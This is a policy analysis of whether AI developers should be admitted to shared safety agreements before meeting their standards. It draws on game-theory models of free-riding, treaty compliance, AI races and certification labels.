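# Admitting AI developers to shared safety agreements before they meet the standards

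## What early admission is and how its effect can be judged

Companies that build advanced AI systems often make safety promises together. Seven made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more followed over the next year. Sixteen companies signed another set at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On September 29, 2026, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Developers also take part in evaluation consortia, bodies through which developers, governments or outside testers share tests, results or access to models. Whoever runs such a body has to decide which developers to admit. The decision is difficult when an applicant's models matter but its safety practices fall short of what members promise.

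A young developer whose newest model is close to the best available might ask to sign a shared safety agreement without ever having published a safety framework, a document that says which risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it will do when a model reaches them. Z.ai, a Chinese company formerly named Zhipu AI, closely fits this description, although it has already signed. It promised a framework when it signed at Seoul, but the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which an expert panel for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine AI companies, found none as of June 3, 2026. Thirteen days later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*,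 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that it performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Refusing to admit a company that has no safety framework does not change its model, but admitting it adds it to a list of companies that should have one.

### Terms and admission rules

An agreement is a set of safety promises that several developers make together. Its standard is the set of practices a member should have, such as a published framework or outside testing. Early admission means letting a developer join before it meets the standard, and the developer that joins this way is the entrant. A body can choose among four admission rules:

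1. Prove first, then join. Under the criteria in the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant to this industry body must already have safety reviews in place and guidelines on public view.
2. Sign now and comply by a date. The Seoul signatories had until the next summit, in France, to publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
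3. Join with lighter duties. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code.
4. Join freely. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments faced no entry test, and nobody set up a way to check on them afterwards, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out.

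Every rule except "prove first" permits early admission. A body can also create provisional membership, a separate status for members that do not yet meet the standard, with fewer benefits or a deadline. The xAI example shows little more than what the lighter-duties rule looks like, since xAI had a published framework and may have had other reasons for skipping the remaining chapters.

### Cannot comply, or will not

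Some developers fall short because they lack the means. Outside testing takes testers and money, and protecting a model's weights (its parameters) from theft takes security staff that a small company may not have. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures have little effect on markets and supply chains, so even a well-meaning company may struggle with steps that need other firms to act too. They also found that some signatories had pledged to secure model weights although they largely do not develop models, so the promise suited them badly.

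Other developers have the means to comply but choose not to. Some free-ride, taking the benefits of an agreement without bearing the cost of complying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains why AI developers are tempted to do this. A bad enough accident at one company could destroy public trust in the whole industry, so every company benefits from its rivals' caution whether or not it is careful itself. The paper also describes a hypothetical founder who does not mind losing money, believes he has solved the safety problem and dismisses warnings. He would not comply either, and threatening his profits would do little to change that.

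When a developer admitted early fails to meet the standards, the right response depends on whether it is unable or unwilling to comply. A developer that is unable to comply needs time, shared tests and perhaps money, and punishing it will mostly drive it away. If it is unwilling, it needs monitoring and something to lose, such as access to other members' findings. A body that mistakes unwillingness for inability will keep extending the deadline while the developer benefits from membership.

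It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer is unable or unwilling to meet the standards. Z.ai and the French developer Mistral both signed at Seoul, and neither had published a framework by June 2026. Yet Z.ai held back the weights of a later model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. It also answered the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, though the institute criticised it for leaving the gravest risks entirely to government guidance. Mistral did not answer, and its chief executive has said that warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics". Outsiders know little about either company's staffing, but neither seems simply unable to publish a framework, and it seems unlikely that help alone would lead them to do so.

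### Four outcomes that can move apart

"Does early admission work?" can mean at least four things, two of which concern compliance and coverage. The compliance rate is the share of promised practices that a member carries out, or the average of that share across members. Coverage is the share of relevant developers that belong to the agreement. For example, Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that six companies signed the September accord, while Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

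Depth is how far an agreement requires members to go beyond what they would do anyway. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile opinion piece, claims that every signatory already operates all four, but it gives no company-by-company evidence. If the claim is right, the signatories could comply fully without changing anything they do.

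The total effect on safety is the most important outcome, and it cannot be inferred from the other three. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyzes the accord using a formal model of developers racing each other. In the model, if audits make safety research more productive, developers respond to the lower risk by racing faster, much as people drive faster on safer roads. This cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain, though the percentages depend on the model's assumptions. A rise in compliance can therefore overstate the rise in safety.

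The more demanding an agreement's standard is, the fewer developers it tends to cover. Early admission is meant to bring in more developers without changing the standard.

### Composition, selection and the right comparison

Suppose an agreement has ten members that each carry out 80 percent of their promises, and it admits an entrant that carries out 30 percent. The average drops to about 75 percent, although no member has changed its behaviour. A fall in the average compliance rate that comes only from adding weaker members is called the composition effect. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the published frameworks and provides a small real example. By December 2025, ten of the first sixteen Seoul signatories had published one, as had two of the four companies that signed later. The rate is 62.5 percent for the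 original sixteen and 60 percent for all twenty, and the difference comes entirely from including the four later signatories.

A selection effect is a difference between members and non-members that existed before anyone joined. Wang and colleagues scored the sixteen White House signatories on their public record, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. The Forum may not have caused this, because it asks applicants for a safety record and its members may already have been ahead when they joined. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) likewise describes the Seoul commitments as pledges by "self-selected participants". The bias can also run the other way. If developers with a poor reputation join to repair it, membership will look harmful even where it helps.

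So comparing the average before and after admission will mislead, and so will comparing members with outsiders. The useful comparison is with what would have happened had the body refused, both to the entrant and to the members already inside. Written out:

$$\Delta = w_e(x_e - y_e) + \sum_i w_i(x_i - y_i)$$

Here $e$ is the entrant and $i$ runs over the existing members. For each developer, $x$ is the share of the standard's practices it carries out if the body admits the entrant, $y$ is the share it would carry out if the body refused, and $w$ is a weight for how much harm its models could do. (This still counts practices, which are only a stand-in for safety.)

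In the earlier example, ten members were at 80 percent. If every developer has equal weight and the entrant would have managed only 10 percent outside the agreement, its 30 percent inside is a gain of 20 points, even though it lowers the average. But if its arrival makes each of the ten members slip from 80 to 78 percent, they lose 20 points in total, which cancels the gain. An audit could miss a two-point slip, so a study that follows only the entrants can easily get the sign of the effect wrong.

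The effect of early admission on existing members is also hard to measure because members change their commitments for other reasons. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approach dangerous thresholds, and that some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. If a body had admitted a weak developer shortly before, it might have blamed the newcomer for a retreat that would have happened anyway. Admission might also have limited the retreat by leaving one fewer rival outside the agreement.

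### The case for early admission and the case against

Advocates of early admission can argue first that signing makes a developer's failures more visible, because others can hold it to a public promise. Z.ai broke a commitment by not having a framework. DeepSeek has no framework either, but it never signed at Seoul and so had no commitment to break. It is uncertain how much this visibility adds, since the Future of Life Institute grades companies whether or not they signed. On its scale, which runs to 4.3, the two signatories without a framework scored 0.88 (Z.ai) and 0.33 (Mistral), while Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which did not sign, scored 0.87 and 0.47. These scores show no obvious effect of signing, but four companies that chose for themselves whether to sign are not enough to establish whether there is one.

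Entrants can also learn from the members' tests and methods. If that helps them, they should improve faster than similar developers that stayed out.

The remaining argument is that admitting a developer early should weaken its reason to undercut more careful members. An outsider can skip the testing, release sooner and take their customers. Early admission should also remove an excuse for weaker pledges, since some leading companies now cite competitors when they loosen theirs. But this works only if the entrant actually does the testing and accepts a later release. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a voluntary pledge on speed does not hold, because each developer still gains by racing.

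Opponents worry that early admission will make membership a less reliable sign of a developer's safety to customers, governments and the public. The September accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, PYMNTS reports in *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, so outsiders can see which developers have joined but not which ones comply. One careless member therefore makes membership less valuable to all of them, and careful members have less reason to spend money on safety. If this is right, we should see existing members do less on safety after a weak developer joins than they would have done otherwise.

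A company admitted early may also change the rules. The accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and a company that joined below the standard would benefit from a lower one. The other members might soften the text to avoid embarrassing it, even if it never won a vote. The compliance rate might then rise while the agreement required less of its members.

Opponents also fear that entrants will use shared information without contributing any. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information about exploitable flaws, threats to their models and worrying capabilities. An entrant could use that information from its first day, and outsiders would struggle to notice if it contributed nothing, because the Forum's February 2026 report that members had shared such information did not say which firms had shared what.

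### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from stated assumptions about costs and benefits, and so which assumptions each side's argument needs, but not whether real developers satisfy those assumptions. Laboratory experiments address selection directly because the experimenter can randomly choose which groups receive a newcomer. However, the players are individuals with small sums at stake, and their situation is very different from that of companies with investors and rivals.

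Statistical studies of industry programmes follow real firms and can compare those that joined with similar firms that did not, though researchers can adjust only for recorded differences. Case histories can trace how a body's rules changed in the years after it admitted a weak member, but they can't show what would have happened if the body had refused.

Audits of AI companies are the most direct evidence but cover the shortest period. Wang and colleagues used 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a zero wherever they found no public proof, so a company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it scores the same as one that does not protect them. They also could not tell what the companies would have done without signing, and they recommend that future commitments include disclosures that would make this clear. The written rules of agreements and consortia show what powers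 a body has over a member that falls short, but not whether it has ever used them.

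## Models of free-riding when a weaker developer joins

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten developers can each run a set of safety tests. Each set costs the developer that runs it 3.5 and is worth 1 to every developer, including that one, because it makes an industry-wide disaster less likely. If all ten run the tests, each ends up with 10 − 3.5 = 6.5. If one stops while the other nine continue, it ends up with 9, because it saves 3.5 and loses only the 1 that its own tests brought it. A developer gains 2.5 by stopping however many of the others are testing, so each does best by not testing, but if all ten stop, each ends up with 0.

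Economists call this a public-good game, because everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, describes environmental protection in the same terms. Countries acting in their own interest protect the environment too little, but all of them could gain from cooperating, so they have a reason to create institutions that make cooperation possible. Economists and political scientists built most of the relevant models for treaties between countries. These models apply fairly well to AI developers when an agreement is voluntary, but less well when a government could order the companies to comply.

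### Agreements that nobody can enforce

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what countries can achieve when no third party can enforce their agreements. The first of his two models solves jointly for the number of signatories, the terms of the agreement and the behaviour of outsiders. *Self-enforcing International Environmental Agreement*, a later extension of this kind of model, defines an agreement as stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, assuming everyone else's membership stays the same.

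The example of the ten developers illustrates these conditions. Assume that members test only if they are better off when all of them test than when none do. Each test costs the developer running it 3.5 and brings 1 to each of the ten developers, so testing is worthwhile only with at least four members. With exactly four, each member gets 0.5 and each of the six outsiders gets 4. No member wants to leave, because the remaining three would stop testing and the leaver would get nothing. No outsider wants to join, because it would spend 3.5 to gain 1 more.

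So the agreement settles at four members and produces a total benefit of 26 units, compared with 65 under full cooperation. With a hundred developers and the same costs, the stable number is still four, but the agreement achieves only about 4 percent of the possible benefit. This example is much cruder than Barrett's models, but it is consistent with the conclusion he drew from both of them, that when many countries share a resource, agreements can do little to improve on what those countries would achieve without cooperating. The small number of frontier AI companies is therefore an advantage.

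A large agreement can also be stable, but in this example only when there is little to gain from it. If the tests cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, testing is worthwhile only if all ten developers take part, and all ten will. Each is then better off by just 0.5.

If a fifth developer joins the four and complies, with the cost back at 3.5, each member gets 1.5. But any of the original four could then leave and get 4, because the entrant's compliance lets the other four carry on without it. An entrant that signs but never tests does no harm in this example, since it would have benefited from the others' tests even as an outsider. It would do harm only if membership involved something the example leaves out, such as information that only members receive, or a label that its bad behaviour makes less credible.

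In Barrett's second model, the countries play a game repeatedly, so members can punish one that cheats. He also requires the agreement to be "renegotiation-proof", which roughly means that a threat counts only if the countries that have to carry it out would not prefer to forgive the cheat and start again. This is a serious problem for a body that relies on expulsion. If the members expel a developer with powerful models, they lose its tests and its promises. The more those matter, the more likely the members are to relent, and the developer can foresee this.

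### Lack of capacity or lack of enforcement

In Barrett's model, countries comply or cheat depending on which benefits them more. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that real countries rarely break treaties deliberately. They blame unclear wording, a lack of money and skilled staff, and the time that large changes take. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after countries signed it, only about half of the members had fully reported their use of these chemicals, as the treaty required. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help.

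Their strongest point in favour of early admission is that an agreement meant to include nearly everyone may have to begin with duties its weakest members can manage, and raise them later. The ozone treaties followed this pattern. In 1985 countries promised little more than to cooperate on research and exchange information. Two years later they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to end it by the same date.

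Chayes and Chayes also argue that an agreement needs only an acceptable level of compliance. Drivers on American interstate highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and most communities seem comfortable with that. But they say that nobody can measure how well countries comply with treaties in general, and they treat the idea that countries tend to comply as a working assumption. They accept that some countries signed human rights treaties without seriously intending to keep them.

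Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that compliance may be high because countries promise so little. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes. The orchestra may have switched to easier pieces, so its few mistakes don't show that rehearsals are useless.

A model of two countries that both tax imports at 100 percent supports this. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other keeps its word, and the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit as the promised cut gets deeper. With the numbers chosen for the model, the threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of endless punishment can sustain a cut of only about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on how the two countries'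 interests are modeled, but deeper cuts need stronger punishment because the temptation grows faster than the benefit.

The two sides interpret some of the same cases differently. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying emissions came before countries had ratified the Montreal Protocol, so the treaty may largely have formalized what polluters were ready to do anyway. (AI Central makes the same complaint about the White House accord of September 2026 in its hostile piece.) If so, the ozone treaties are weaker evidence that starting with light duties can lead members to do more later.

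Oil tankers are another disputed case. For over two decades, a treaty limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and they exceeded the limit many times over. In 1978 governments began requiring separate ballast tanks instead. Ports could now detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty. But a missing tank is much easier to spot than oil released in the middle of the ocean, and they agree that greater transparency was critical. Because both changed at once, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

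Their best evidence against the capacity explanation probably comes from fishing agreements. Monitoring catches costs money, but the main violators of the agreements they discuss were often rich countries that could have afforded it. Those countries saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that others would ignore.

Help could work as Chayes and Chayes describe for a small AI developer that struggles to protect its model weights. Publishing a safety framework is much cheaper, and a well-funded developer that still hasn't published one years after promising to looks more like the rich fishing countries. So a body could reasonably give an entrant extra time to secure its weights but not to publish a framework.

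### Starting small and admitting others later

Downs and colleagues suggested in passing that an agreement might work better if it excluded countries that would often break its rules. The remaining members could then set and enforce a stricter standard, which might make up for the lost coverage. They did not claim to know whether this trade-off was real. In 1998 the three returned to the question in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, which examines why so many organisations start with a few members and expand later.

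*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) explains a model of multilateral agreements using the example of eleven countries that share a body of water. The countries are numbered from 1, which wants the strictest limit on pollution, to 11, which wants the loosest. The members choose a single limit for all of them by simple majority vote, so the member in the middle gets the limit it wants. If all eleven join at the start, the middle member is country 6. If only the five strictest join, the middle member is country 3, and the limit is much stricter. The five can then admit each remaining country once it becomes willing to accept a limit like theirs.

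Gilligan uses a simple majority for brevity, whereas Downs, Rocke and Barsoom assumed a two-thirds rule. The difference matters if the founders admit countries that still want a looser limit. Suppose the five founders have settled on country 3's limit and admit countries 6, 7 and 8 in turn. Under a simple majority, the members who want a looser limit win once country 7 joins, with four votes out of seven. Under the two-thirds rule, they still fall short when country 8 joins, with five out of eight. Country 9 gives them exactly two-thirds, but only if country 4 votes with them, and country 4 wants just a small change. If the countries' preferred limits are evenly spaced, the limit never gets as loose as country 5 would like, even after all eleven countries have joined.

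Whether entrants can weaken the standard depends a good deal on the voting rule. A body that admits developers early but gives them no vote on the standard until they meet it would remove this particular danger. A large entrant would still exert informal pressure, which the model does not include.

Gilligan makes a more basic objection to the model. A lax member loosens the limit for everybody only because all members in the model must have the same limit, and many agreements set different ones. The Kyoto Protocol, for instance, gave its members different emission targets. A single limit also has the odd effect that, under the agreement among the five strictest countries, countries 1 and 2 could pollute more than they did before and still comply.

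In Gilligan's own model, each country has a level of pollution it would choose if left alone, and it would like all the others to pollute nothing. One country proposes a list of members with a separate limit for each. If every country on the list accepts, the agreement begins. If any refuses, a randomly chosen country makes the next proposal. Because the limits are separate, a lax country can join with a modest target without loosening anyone else's. Its cut may be small, but the others benefit from it and may be willing to cut more in return, so they gain nothing by keeping it out. Gilligan finds that the trade-off between breadth and depth disappears, and that broader agreements can even be deeper.

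He thinks this explains why the founders of some important agreements wanted as many members as possible. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the postwar treaty on trade barriers, began in 1947 with 23 members, or about 60 percent of the world's market economies. India was an early member, although its trade policy was among the most protectionist in the world. When the Montreal Protocol took effect, its members accounted for 82 percent of the world's use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals.

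Separate obligations have drawbacks that this argument leaves out. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier compare two kinds of waste. A single agreement wastes inducements because it offers the same ones to countries that find compliance easy and to those that find it hard. Tailoring the terms avoids this but requires many more negotiations. With a couple of dozen AI developers, the extra negotiating might be manageable. Strict members may worry more about competitors having lighter duties, and if so, they could start asking for lighter duties themselves.

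Later work also suggests that the choice between breadth and depth is not simple. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that a single scale from shallow to deep is misleading because depth has several dimensions, including how specific the obligations are. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off is present when a large group of countries first negotiates a deal, because their wishes differ so much, but should be absent from follow-up deals. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* also considers how long agreements last. In its model, membership can start small and become large over time, and the choice is between narrow, deep agreements that last and broad, shallow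 ones that do not.

Safety frameworks are closer to Gilligan's model than to the voting model. Each developer writes its own, so an entrant's weak framework doesn't change the others. The White House accord is closer to a single rule, because it sets the same four layers of control for every company. An entrant that helps decide what counts as an adequate outside audit therefore helps decide it for the other members too.

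### When compliance pays for the entrant

A small repeated game helps show whether a particular entrant will keep its promises after joining, which the analysis so far does not address. Suppose membership is worth $m$ to a developer in each period and complying costs it $c$. If it skimps on compliance, it saves $c$, but the body catches it with probability $p$ and ends its membership for good. The developer values a benefit one period away at only a fraction $d$ of the same benefit now.

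A complying member gains $m-c$ in every period. By skimping once, it gains an extra $c$ today and risks losing $m-c$ in every later period, a stream worth $\frac{d}{1-d}(m-c)$ today. Compliance therefore pays if

$$c \le p \times \frac{d}{1-d} \times (m-c)$$

With $m=10$ and $d=0.9$, which are again invented numbers, a developer with a cost of 4 complies if the chance of getting caught is at least 0.07. One with a cost of 8 needs a chance of at least 0.44. If the other members share their tests and methods with it and its cost drops to 6, then 0.17 is enough. Help and monitoring can thus partly replace each other. But if the cost of complying is more than 10, the developer won't comply even if detection is certain, because the cost exceeds the value of membership.

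The timing of the benefits can matter more than any of this. A developer often gets much of what it wants from an agreement on the day it signs, such as headlines, a photograph with a president, or an easier conversation with a large customer. In the example, a benefit of 10 per period, starting now, has a present value of 100. The table shows how the required chance of getting caught changes if the developer receives 50 or 60 of that 100 on signing day. In the last column, the benefit is steady but the developer is much less patient.

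| Cost of complying | 10 each period | 50 on signing day, then 5 each period | 60 on signing day, then 4 each period | 10 each period, but d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.44 | never complies | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.17 | never complies | never complies | never complies |
| 8 | 0.44 | never complies | never complies | never complies |

Membership is worth 100 in each of the first three cases, but expulsion takes away only the benefits a developer has not yet received. If it receives 60 at the start, even the developer with the lowest cost of compliance has no reason to comply. This is a strong argument for provisional membership, in which the body withholds shared findings, voting rights or permission to advertise membership until the entrant meets the standard, so that the entrant still has something to lose.

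The last column is particularly worrying for AI, because a developer that expects the race to be decided within a year or two has little reason to care about the benefits of membership after that.

The chance of getting caught depends on what information is available about compliance. According to Dai, who studies how treaties gather this information, scholars often credit international institutions with supplying it but have made little effort to explain how they do so. Their methods can differ greatly. The organisation behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, carries out both routine and special inspections. In an AI agreement whose members publish no audit results, the chance of getting caught depends almost entirely on what members can see of one another.

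Detection deters skimping only if it can lead to expulsion. If a body detects half of all skimping but expels only one in four of the developers it catches, $p$ is 0.125. That is still high enough to deter the developer with a cost of 4, but no longer the one with a cost of 6. Barrett's point about forgiveness suggests that the most important developers will face the lowest effective $p$.

Existing members face the same incentives, and an entrant can change them. Suppose one careless newcomer makes the label less credible and lowers the value of membership from 10 to 9. For a member with a cost of 4, the chance of getting caught needed to keep it compliant barely changes, rising from 0.07 to 0.09. For a member with a cost of 8, it doubles from 0.44 to 0.89. A bad admission is therefore most likely to cause lapses among members that were already only just complying.

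The example depends on members getting benefits that outsiders don't. If the main benefit is a safer industry, an expelled developer keeps most of it, so $m$ is small and the agreement is again a public-good game.

### Models of an AI race

Treaties on pollution and trade leave out a major concern for AI developers, that being careful may mean coming second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) puts this concern at the centre of its model, in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and $1-e$ if a rival wins without one, where $e$ is enmity, or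 how much a team minds losing.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, what matters is the gap $g$ between the best two. If the leader chooses safety $s$, the runner-up can overtake it by choosing a level just below $s-g$, and would then expect about $s-g$. By letting the leader win, it would expect $(1-e)s$. Overtaking is better whenever $es$ is greater than $g$, so the most safety that the leader can afford is

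$$s = \frac{g}{e}$$

or 1, if $g$ is larger than $e$. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, its safety rises to 0.4.

An agreement could therefore help just by making the two leading developers less hostile, even if the weaker one doesn't change its practices. But if membership also gives the runner-up know-how that cuts the gap from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety falls back to 0.2. A body that admits a close competitor early should be much more careful about sharing anything that speeds up development than about sharing safety tests, where the two can be distinguished. A developer far behind the top two has no effect on the result in this version of the model, whether it joins or not.

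Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger, and that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. The second finding is a concern for evaluation consortia, because members may learn from shared results exactly how close their rivals are. But it depends heavily on the model's assumptions that the winner takes everything, that the race happens once, and that teams can't make safety cheaper, even though doing so is a large part of a consortium's purpose.

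Those teams also have no way to bind themselves. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) gives developers that option in an evolutionary model, where they tend to copy whichever strategies are doing well. Punishing all risky behaviour can backfire in this model, because some risks are worth taking for faster progress. The alternative lets developers choose whether to pledge to act safely, and punishes only those that break their pledge. This led to good outcomes for society in all the short races the paper examined.

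That is consistent with the 2026 model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, where a voluntary pledge on speed does not hold. Han and his colleagues let developers choose whether to make a pledge but penalise them for breaking it. Without a penalty, a pledge leaves each developer with the same reason to race as before.

Penalties should also affect who applies. If breaking a pledge brings a heavy penalty, a developer that doesn't intend to comply is better off not joining, so most of those that ask to join early will be developers that expect to reach the standard. The White House accord has no penalties, so a developer that plans to ignore it loses nothing by signing.

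## Models of what membership tells outsiders

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that consumers cannot directly judge the safety of a complex AI model, just as they cannot judge the safety of aviation software. Waiting to see which products fail is dangerous if the failures may be catastrophic or irreversible. If outsiders can see which developers belong to an agreement but not which ones comply, they have little choice but to treat every member as an average one.

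### Crediting every member with the average

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that outsiders give each member a credit of

$$100 \times \frac{\text{members that meet the standard}}{\text{all members}}$$

Members earn credit, which stands for benefits such as extra sales and easier dealings with governments, and non-members earn none. If an agreement has six members that all comply, each earns 100. If it then admits four developers that don't comply, outsiders know that only six of the ten members meet the standard but can't tell which six, so each member earns 60.

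A member whose compliance costs 70 used to gain 30 from complying and belonging. It now loses 10, and would do better to leave and stop complying. Its departure lowers the credit for everyone else, which may push out the next member. If the six members' costs are 70, 58, 52, 45, 35 and 25, they all leave in turn:

| Compliant members | Non-compliant entrants | Credit for each | Cost of the next member to leave |
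|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 60 | 70 |
| 5 | 4 | 56 | 58 |
| 4 | 4 | 50 | 52 |
| 3 | 4 | 43 | 45 |
| 2 | 4 | 33 | 35 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 25 |

In the end only the four entrants remain, and the label is worth nothing. This collapse depends on the compliance costs being so close together. If compliance cost the other five members 50 or less, only the first member would leave, and the credit would settle at about 56.

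The example also assumes that the body makes its original members comply or leave. If nobody checks, a member can stay without complying. With six members and no entrants, a member that stops complying saves 70 and lowers the credit only from 100 to 83, so it gains 53. Its compliance is worth 100 to the six together but only about 17 to itself. All six would therefore stop complying before any entrant arrived.

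If nobody checks whether members meet the standard, the membership label has little credibility for a new member to damage. Dilution is mainly a risk for a body that enforces its standard on existing members but exempts newcomers.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes the same problem in used cars. Owners know whether their car is a bad one, a "lemon", but buyers don't, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

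In his model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 want to sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. A lower price drives away the owners of the best remaining cars, and a higher price never raises the average quality enough. No cars sell at any price, although every car is worth more to buyers than to its owner.

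Akerlof described adverse selection in health insurance for people over 65, where a higher premium drives away healthier customers and leaves the insurer with those who cost more to insure. A safety agreement that is easy to join faces a similar risk, because a shared label is most valuable to developers whose own records would earn them the least trust.

Akerlof also explains why members have so little private reason to comply. When buyers judge a seller by a group average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group. He points out that a school can certify its students' abilities only if employers trust it, so an unreliable school harms its good students too. A careful developer in a discredited agreement has much the same problem.

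The comparison with cars has limits. A developer that leaves an agreement can still sell its models, so the market survives even if the label becomes worthless. Akerlof's buyers also know the average quality on offer, whereas outsiders may not know how many members comply. If outsiders wrongly believe that all ten do, they will keep giving each member 100. The careful members then lose nothing until an accident or an audit corrects the mistake, but in the meantime outsiders trust four developers that they shouldn't.

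### Audits, disclosure and sanctions

The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash treat voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. Like a golf club, a programme's label can serve many members at once while excluding everyone else. In *Green Clubs*, Potoski and Prakash (2013) explain that members' main expense in obtaining the label is cleaner production, which benefits the public. Firms decide whether to join and then whether to comply, and in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Prakash and Potoski expect monitoring and enforcement to influence compliance.

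Their theory includes three tools against shirking (joining without complying): outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. In the example with six members, publishing each member's audit result would be enough to prevent shirking. A compliant member would earn 100 and a non-compliant one nothing, so even the member with a cost of 70 would comply.

If the results stay private, the body also needs a sanction. That member gains 53 by stopping, so if audits catch half of all shirkers, the penalty must be at least 107. This is more than the credit from a whole period of membership, so expulsion would work only if the member also lost later benefits, as in the repeated game. Industry bodies may not be free to impose other penalties. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) notes that antitrust law often forbids them to control or punish their members.

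A body with good audits can admit members with poor past records. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is open to firms with poor legal records as long as they set up a management system that passes an audit. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, suggest that the audits address deliberate rule-breaking, while the management system helps firms that don't know the rules. They found that joining improved compliance with the law, but had no direct evidence that it did so in these ways. Even so, admitting a developer with a bad record that now meets the standard doesn't dilute the label the way admitting one still below the standard does.

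*The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares more than 400 programmes, concludes that weak monitoring lets members shirk even where the standards are strong, and that outsiders struggle to tell which programmes are weakly monitored.

AI developers may be especially hard to check. *AI Certification* (2021) discusses "Potemkin attributes", which nobody can detect without inside information. One is probably whether a developer tested a model before its own staff began using it. The label can cover such a practice only if auditors have access to the company's records or staff.

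Club theory also gives a reason to want more members, since each new one helps advertise the label, which can make it more valuable to the others. Potoski and Prakash add, however, that a label held by everyone would do little to identify the leaders. The credit formula leaves out the publicity benefit, but this may not matter much here, because an agreement that already includes the best-known AI companies probably gains little publicity from one more.

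### When one company's accident hurts the others

Excluding developers that don't meet the standards protects the credibility of membership, but an excluded developer's accident may still damage members' reputations. King, Lenox and Barnett argued in 2002 that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons" when outsiders can't judge each firm separately, so one firm's mistakes harm the reputations of all.

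Barnett and King cite research in which one company's drug recall lowered the share prices of 50 rivals by 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that recalled them. Barnett and King's own study covers 92 accidents in the American chemical industry between 1980 and 2000. Before the 1984 disaster at Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people, an average accident lowered the share prices of other firms in the same line of business by about 0.3 percent. Afterwards, it lowered them by about 1.1 percent.

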